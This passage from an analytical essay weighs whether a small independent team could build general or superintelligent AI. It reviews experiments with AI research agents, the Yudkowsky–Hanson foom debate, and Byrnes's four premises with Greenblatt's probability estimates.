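But the papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, and both graders rejected them. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the human researchers' first ideas, then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and argued that no such method could work. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

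The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again. The quality of the reviews is somewhat encouraging for a person working alone, who could use them in place of some criticism from colleagues. However, both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

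Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. The model found a better dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and produced another weak paper with no new contribution.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the team's core members are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team published the reviews so that others can dispute them, and it also published the agents' records for the paper that is now public. The tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current agents may do better.

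For a small project, the bigger gap in the evidence is that Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could replace a researcher while working without human direction. A competent researcher who saw an agent abandon its plan after five hours could have sent it back to work. A lone researcher only needs agents to replace colleagues, and no comparable experiment has tested one expert working with agents against a team.

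*The Independent AI Researcher in 2026* (rolandnsharp, 2026) describes how one independent researcher, Roland, built Vidya, a language model with 1.25 million weights that uses symbolic rules to limit which words it can produce. Claude Code wrote most of Vidya in days, and the model trains on an ordinary processor in 30 minutes. Roland chose the design and judged the output. He found that the hard part was now knowing what to build, rather than writing the code.

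Vidya's sample answers are mostly fragments of philosophical prose. Roland doesn't compare Vidya with the same network without the rules, so his account can't show how much the rules help. He also accepts that he doesn't fully understand every algorithm in the system. That is a serious problem when a new method fails, because someone who can't follow the code can't tell whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. With a standard neural network, they could at least compare their results with published ones.

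### The laboratories have agents too

Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to automate its experiments as he did, with groups of agents testing ideas on small models and moving the best to larger ones. If agents made all researchers ten times as productive, one person would do the work of ten, but a company with 1,000 researchers would still do 1,000 times as much. The company would also have more GPUs to test the agents' ideas, and a small project with no spare GPUs gains little from more ideas.

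Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI companies are to progress that keeps accelerating without more staff or chips. In their model, this requires each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it has been rising. They also list AI agents' lack of "taste" as a possible reason human labour could remain a bottleneck. If they are right, this kind of acceleration is not yet widening the companies' lead over small projects, but a small project couldn't count on that lasting.

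Agents arguably help individuals more than large companies. An agent that knows a fair amount about many subjects would reduce the burden of knowledge that Benjamin Jones described, whereas a large company already employs the specialists it needs. Relative speed also matters less if the individual and the company are looking for different things. A person who can finally test a neglected theory is better off, even if OpenAI can test its own ideas faster.

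Outsiders may get weaker agents than the laboratories do. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Open-weight models lag several months behind the strongest models, but no company can change or withdraw a downloaded copy.

### Would a method found this way be independent?

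A person who works with AI agents depends less on colleagues but more on existing methods, because the agents are products of large-scale deep learning.

Suppose AI agents help someone find a way of learning that uses no neural networks and runs on one GPU. The finished system would be independent of deep learning if other people could build and train it from a written description, without a language model. Its discovery would still have depended on deep learning, because the agents run on language models. If the agents also wrote the training data, even the finished system would get some of its abilities from deep learning.

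The kind of independence that matters depends on the reason for asking. A government that wants to control AI by limiting data centres would care mainly about whether the finished system needs them. But a system that doesn't need them would be poor evidence that a lone researcher could have developed it without the AI industry.

Agents might also make an unusual discovery less likely. Land found that models often agreed on the same wrong answer to a hard puzzle, and few of them would probably suggest a method that most of the field has missed. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment began with much the same ideas as the experts. That is useful in an established field, but less useful to someone who thinks the experts are pursuing the wrong ideas.

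A similar experiment could test this. The Thousand Brains Project, for example, could give an agent a question whose answer the project's researchers had found but not yet published, then grade the agent's work. An agent that kept returning to neural networks would be a poor partner for someone trying to replace them.

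## Is there a simple core of intelligence that a small group could find?

People who believe a small group could build general intelligence often think it depends on a few ideas that would fit in a short program. Others think it takes thousands of small improvements and a huge store of knowledge, which only a large industry can supply. This debate began before neural networks became the dominant approach to AI.

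### A few deep insights or many small ones?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, and MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013. Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group with a few deep insights. Their program would then improve its own design, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He thought an unimpressive system might become a superintelligence within weeks or even days, meaning it would work things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field. He called this jump "foom".

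Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar layout, but only humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability.

Hanson thought that innovation comes mostly from many small contributions, which spread as people copy and trade with one another. To see what Yudkowsky's scenario would require, he imagined a project that found 20 deep insights, each of which doubled its system's effectiveness. Together they would improve the system by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought even that would be far too little for one project to overtake the rest of the world, and he saw no sign of so many powerful insights in AI research. He saw researchers reusing a few designs in systems that knew too little, which is why he admired Cyc.

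Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that sudden leaps are more likely in fields where few people are working. In a crowded, profitable field, people quickly make any improvement that would earn money, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a great system first. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled in a single year.

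Christiano also answered the argument from chimpanzees, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies try to make every version of their systems useful. Looking back on the debate later, he noted that AI projects had grown to a billion-dollar scale, and wrote that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI "looks if anything even more improbable and crazy ...".

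A breakthrough can be sudden without coming from a small team. Christiano and Yudkowsky each forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which slightly favours Yudkowsky's view on the speed of progress, but they came from two large companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

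LLMs match part of what Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano each expected. Their basic design is simple and general, as Yudkowsky expected, unlike Cyc's millions of rules. Much of their ability comes from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. Large companies built them in steps while competing for customers, as Christiano would have predicted. Anyone who still expects a small group to succeed has to explain why the next method wouldn't need so much content or an industry to build it.

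### Byrnes's four premises

Steven Byrnes made the most detailed recent attempt in *Foom & Doom 1*, which he published in June 2025. He agrees with much of Yudkowsky's scenario but doesn't think it requires a program that improves itself. His argument has four main premises:

1. LLMs will never reach general intelligence, even with more training and better tools.
2. The human cortex shows that a fairly simple learning algorithm can reach it.
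3. That algorithm needs very little compute.
4. Only 0 to 30 person-years of work separate its first impressive result from superintelligence.

If all four are true, a small group could build a superintelligence while most people still regarded its method as a curiosity. Byrnes considers this the most likely outcome.

### Could language models get there first?

If LLMs can reach general intelligence, the companies with the largest computers will probably build it before a small group finds an alternative. Byrnes's example of something LLMs couldn't do in 2025 was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. One reader objected that hardly any people can do that either. Byrnes replied that he had chosen an extreme example to show how far AI still had to go, and that almost everyone carries out projects well beyond what LLMs could do at the time.

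LLMs have since taken on much longer jobs, such as translating Bun's code and, according to Anthropic, formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer could check the work in both cases, and agents did much worse at open-ended research. This progress makes Byrnes's premise harder to believe than it was in 2025, but doesn't refute it.

Byrnes responded to a year of this progress in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (July 2026). He argues that LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and much less from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. To illustrate this, he measures how much each kind of training raises the chance of solving a problem:

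bits = log₂(chance after training / chance before training)

In an example with made-up numbers, Byrnes supposes that an untrained network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing the solution. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation therefore contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. Byrnes accepts that the difference between 0.1% and 90% matters a great deal in practice.

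One reader pointed out that some bits matter far more than others. A model uses some to store which pastry a bakery is known for, while a general learning procedure might fit in 500 lines of code. Byrnes broadly agreed. Another of his examples shows how much a small change can matter. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises that to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call this a new way of solving the problem, but the model can now do something it almost never could before.

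Byrnes makes a similar point about recent mathematical results from LLMs. Mathematicians could understand at least some of the results quickly because the results used familiar concepts. AlphaZero, by contrast, went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within days. Byrnes sees nothing comparable in LLMs, which in his view absorb what people already know and add a little to it.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes considers what a model with frozen weights can learn. He imagines training a transformer to imitate another program as that program learns an Atari game from scratch. The other program improves by changing its weights millions of times. The transformer, with its own weights frozen, would have to reproduce the effect of those changes just by processing a longer record of the game. Byrnes doubts it could. For the same reason, he thinks an LLM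 couldn't master a wholly new science from a textbook in its prompt.

That is a plausible limit on frozen models, but developers can also update the weights. Byrnes says that his argument doesn't cover a system that does this well, and that such a system might exist. When a reader mentioned a Sakana AI method that quickly turns a document into weight changes, Byrnes replied that it wasn't what he meant by "real" continual learning. His standard is demanding, and nobody can test an LLM against it soon. He imagines sealing a group of geniuses in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years and finding that they have invented entire new sciences.

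Byrnes still thinks people have a way of figuring things out that LLMs don't have, "not now and not ever". He says he is stating this opinion without defending it and finds it hard to turn into concrete predictions. The premise is therefore difficult to test and doesn't justify much confidence.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He estimates about a 65% chance that LLMs will be the main route to AGI if it arrives before 2035. He could imagine revising this estimate, but probably not to below 30% or above 90%.

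### What the cortex proves

The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from a nearly random state and accounts for most of human intelligence. Even if he is wrong, the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. With about three billion letters at two bits each, the genome holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

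This is good evidence that a compact learning algorithm exists, but it doesn't make the algorithm easy to find. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as about 125 characters of text, yet there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible programs of that length. Byrnes himself notes that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms choose among only about 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Researchers therefore need to understand the problem well enough to rule out almost all possible programs before searching, and the length of the final program is no guide to how long that will take.

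Byrnes compares the search for a simple core of intelligence to attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has remained unproven since 1859 despite a $1 million prize. A proof may turn out to be elegant despite taking so long to find. This is a fair answer to the objection that somebody would already have found a simple core, but it also suggests that a small group could work on the problem for decades and fail. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in very profitable fields, though he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come earlier.

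Some researchers think deep learning has already found much of what makes the cortex work. One reader quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI, as writing that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another reader, who had modelled deeper parts of the brain, suspected that the main thing LLMs lack is an equivalent of those parts. If so, companies might reach general intelligence by adding one to their existing models.

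Byrnes replies that nobody knows how the cortex works. He says that dozens of theories of its layers contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are toy models. He argues that if one of the theories were complete, people could turn it into a program with human abilities. A critic objects that even a perfect copy of the brain's algorithm would look stupid without years of upbringing, so a poor simulation doesn't prove that the theory behind it is wrong. Byrnes accepts that the program would need somewhere to learn, but he thinks a simple virtual world and internet access would be enough.

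Byrnes's best example of learning without imitation is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created among themselves without ever having been exposed to a grammatical language. He argues that an LLM trained on text without grammar would not do the same. The example shows that human learning involves more than copying, but the children also had human brains, bodies and one another's company, and reproducing those conditions might be harder than writing the algorithm.

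The premise about compute is more doubtful than the existence of the algorithm. Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough, but he doesn't defend that guess in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that, in that case, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method is known. A small project could then afford to build one, but it would have many competitors.

### The last 30 person-years

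Thirty person-years is three years' work for a team of ten. Byrnes contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. He says that scenario puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He expects the last stage to take two years at most. It might take almost no time, because a single training run could turn an unimpressive system into a superintelligent one.

Byrnes starts counting only when the new method does something impressive that LLMs can't, such as contributing to AI research in a new way. He expects most of the work to come before that point, so his figure of 0 to 30 person-years does not measure how much work a small group starting today would have to do. He guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but admits that nobody knows.

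He expects the final stage to be short because a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did, instead of starting by copying human text. Any flaw that would keep it from superintelligence would probably also have kept it from using language or doing useful research. Once it reached human level, more training and a little more work would take it further.

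Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core implies a short final stage. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from that core to current models took years of research. Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that LLMs improved for so long partly because they rely on data and compute in ways that a brain-like system would not.

Greenblatt also points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that even with AlphaZero's approach, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes guessed that training a human-level system would take a couple of weeks on ten H100s. If the same multiple applied, training a superintelligence on 32 H100s would take between about four months and three and a half years. Unlike a Go program,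 a program learning to run a business or a laboratory would also have to wait for real results.

Another objection is that the brain evolved in steps. If its algorithm contains, say, 20 innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, because evolution keeps changes that help immediately. Researchers who discovered the first few might therefore get a mediocre general intelligence, or one extremely expensive to run, and then spend years finding the rest. A reader defended Byrnes with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

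The steam engine shows that a sudden result is possible, but researchers could usually fill in missing pieces with parts of an LLM, and Greenblatt expects them to. He also thinks they would train early versions of a new system on human data to make them useful sooner. Byrnes believes such training would do more harm than good. He says a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat a puzzling remark, whereas a person would ask what it means. But a company could train a system to imitate human experts first and train it for understanding afterwards, so his example doesn't rule out a gradual transition.

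Byrnes asks what would slow progress down if all the essential parts were already working. Greenblatt thinks it would take time to make the system efficient, because he expects early versions to need far more compute than a brain does. A company with a large cluster could use an inefficient version while a small project was still trying to make it affordable. Greenblatt's account seems more likely than Byrnes's, because the first version of a technology is usually inefficient, but it depends on the large company trying the method at all.

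### What Greenblatt's 3% measures

Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 3% that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The team would have to do this before any larger, better-resourced group creates powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of government restrictions.

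This probability is lower than the probability that a small team ever builds AGI, because the team would also have to succeed before any large company and go beyond human level within two weeks. To use invented numbers, if a small team had a 10% chance of getting there first, and then a 30% chance of making the whole jump within two weeks, the probability would be 3%.

Since a superintelligence would also be an AGI, Greenblatt's probability that a small team builds AGI by some method must be at least 3% under the same assumptions, and could be much higher. But his estimate doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the chance that a small team rejecting deep learning builds AGI, because he doesn't say which method the team would use.

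His estimate is tentative. It reflects his own reasoning, and he would raise it slightly in a formal forecast out of respect for people who find the scenario more plausible. He expects the transition to take roughly six months to a few years, partly because he thinks compute drives progress and partly because people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one.

Greenblatt thinks the huge investment in AI also counts somewhat against a sudden jump. People who expected gradual progress could predict this investment, while Yudkowsky expected earlier systems to have little economic effect. Greenblatt treats this as evidence of about two to one against a sudden jump. Someone who gave a sudden jump a 50% chance should lower that to 33%, but someone who gave it 90% should lower that only to 82%.

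Greenblatt puts the chance of a large, sudden jump of any origin at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20% at any point before extremely capable superintelligence. He defines a large jump as at least two years of ordinary progress at once, equivalent to perhaps 400 times as much compute. More available compute, more researchers and partial automation of their work all make such a jump more plausible. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate it. But either a company with 100,000 GPUs or a small team could produce such a jump, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance of a breakthrough by a small team.

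A new paradigm could also arrive without any jump. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates a 25% chance of an advance as important as LLMs within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within five. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that a paradigm of age a survives another t years is

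a / (a + t)

This equals 75% when t is a third of a. The essay treats LLMs as nine years old and deep learning as 16, so t is three years for LLMs and just over five for deep learning. The rule is very rough because it ignores everything we know about AI except the age of its methods. It also can't show whether the discovery will come from three people in a university or 3,000 in a company.

### A community with few chips

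Byrnes is closer to his critics on the need for other researchers than the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" suggests. He expects progress to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. They would borrow the best parts of one another's work and use tools that others maintain. LLMs would help too, though he compares their role to that of a search engine or a programming library.

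Neuroscience matters even more to his argument. He thinks that once researchers understand in broad outline how the brain learns, they can draw on some 100,000 existing papers about its details whenever they get stuck. This is one reason he expects the last stage to be so short. The 30 person-years exclude the laboratory work behind those papers, and no small group could have done that work.

He therefore argues against dependence on compute, but assumes heavy dependence on other people's ideas. He thinks a small group outside the big AI companies could put the final pieces together, perhaps in secret, but it would be finishing work that thousands of researchers had started. His argument gives little support to someone who ignores the literature and works from first principles.

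The two sides disagree more about what outsiders would see beforehand. Greenblatt expects somebody with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research first. Byrnes expects the winning method to look like probabilistic programming does now, a niche subject with a few good results and some enthusiasts, so the absence of an impressive rival to LLMs is only weak evidence against him. If a brain-like system did useful work that LLMs couldn't, and then improved slowly over five years in the hands of hundreds of researchers, his account of the final stage would be wrong.
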